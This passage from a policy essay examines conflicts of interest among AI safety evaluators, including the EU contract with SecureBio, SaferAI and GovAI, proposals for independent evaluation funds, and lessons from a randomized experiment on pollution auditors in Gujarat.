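Under this arrangement, a developer can't stop hiring an evaluator after a bad result. If the regulator can also require access to a model, the evaluator doesn't need the developer's goodwill to get it. But the Commission, which decides whether to renew the contract, has its own interests. It may want to show that its law works, or worry about harming European AI companies.

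The members still have other sources of income. SecureBio, for example, licenses tests to developers, so the Commission could end up judging models with a test that their developers already use. SecureBio's private holdout questions would help reveal whether developers had tuned their models to the test. It would be safer still if the Commission kept some of the new tests for itself and barred SecureBio from licensing them to anyone.

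SaferAI's position is also awkward because it helped write the EU code of practice that calls for risk modeling and now has a share in a contract to monitor risk. People who wrote a rule often understand it best, but they are unlikely to tell the Commission it was a mistake. The contract also puts SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI on one team. If they later publish similar conclusions, readers should treat those conclusions as less independent than they would have been before the contract.

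Kalkar and colleagues propose a way to fund evaluations without drawing on a regulator's own budget. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund that neither they nor the evaluators help govern. The fund would choose the evaluator and pay for completed stages of work, whatever the findings. It would also keep a reserve for repeat assessments, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The closest model is the US body that oversees company auditors, which collects compulsory fees from public companies and brokers.

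Voluntary funds are easier to start but also easier to abandon. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take that money back, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on the company for more. Under a proposal published in Tech Policy Press, the Frontier Model Forum would help start a common fund. That would be quick to arrange, but it would give the developers behind the Forum a good deal of influence over the fund's first decisions.

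### The experiment on pollution auditors

Good evidence for changing who pays comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, so the auditors had a strong incentive to please them. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%.

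In the experiment, researchers randomly chose which of 473 plants would come under a new auditing system. They assigned auditors to those plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other technicians remeasured some of the chimneys to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year more accurate auditors earned more. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

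The changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The misconduct was also far worse than anything shown among AI evaluators. There is no evidence that any of the five groups has invented a result, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

| Change in Gujarat | Could AI evaluation copy it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A central fund pays a fixed fee | Yes, if developers agree or a law compels them | Staff to run the fund and set fees |
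| Chance decides who audits whom | Only where several groups are qualified | Training and security checks for more evaluators |
| Someone else repeats a sample of measurements | Yes for test scores, no for the probability of an epidemic | Extra testing and a second round of access |
| Accurate auditors earn more | Only where a repeat test can show who was right | Evaluators may avoid difficult judgements |

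Random assignment would be the hardest rule to copy. Choosing an evaluator at random achieves nothing if only one can do the work, and SecureBio has few rivals in biology. Random assignment would be easier in cyber security, where more companies are paid to test software, though many of them also sell services to developers.

Repeat tests look like the best place to start. SecureBio's AI work cost $700,000 for six months in early 2024, or $1.4 million a year. At that rate, having another group repeat one in five assessments would have cost at most about $280,000 a year, and probably much less, because part of SecureBio's budget paid for building tests that the second group could reuse. The team has grown since, so the figure would be higher now. The evaluator shouldn't know in advance which assessments the second group will repeat, or it could take more care over those.

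A funder can check a panel's risk estimates by paying for a second panel, even though nobody can remeasure the risk itself, such as next year's chance of an epidemic. SaferAI spent about $10,000 and eight weeks on its human panel for the ransomware model. For a similar sum, someone with no connection to SaferAI could recruit different experts and ask them the same questions. Recruiting them might be harder than raising the money, since most of the experts SaferAI approached didn't take part.

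Coefficient Giving could set aside a small part of each large grant for repeating some of the grantee's work, and let an outside body choose both the study and the team. It wouldn't need a new law or a developer's permission to do this. Coefficient Giving would still be paying the second team, so it would still influence which questions researchers study. But a grantee would find it harder to keep getting the answer it expected by asking the same kind of people.
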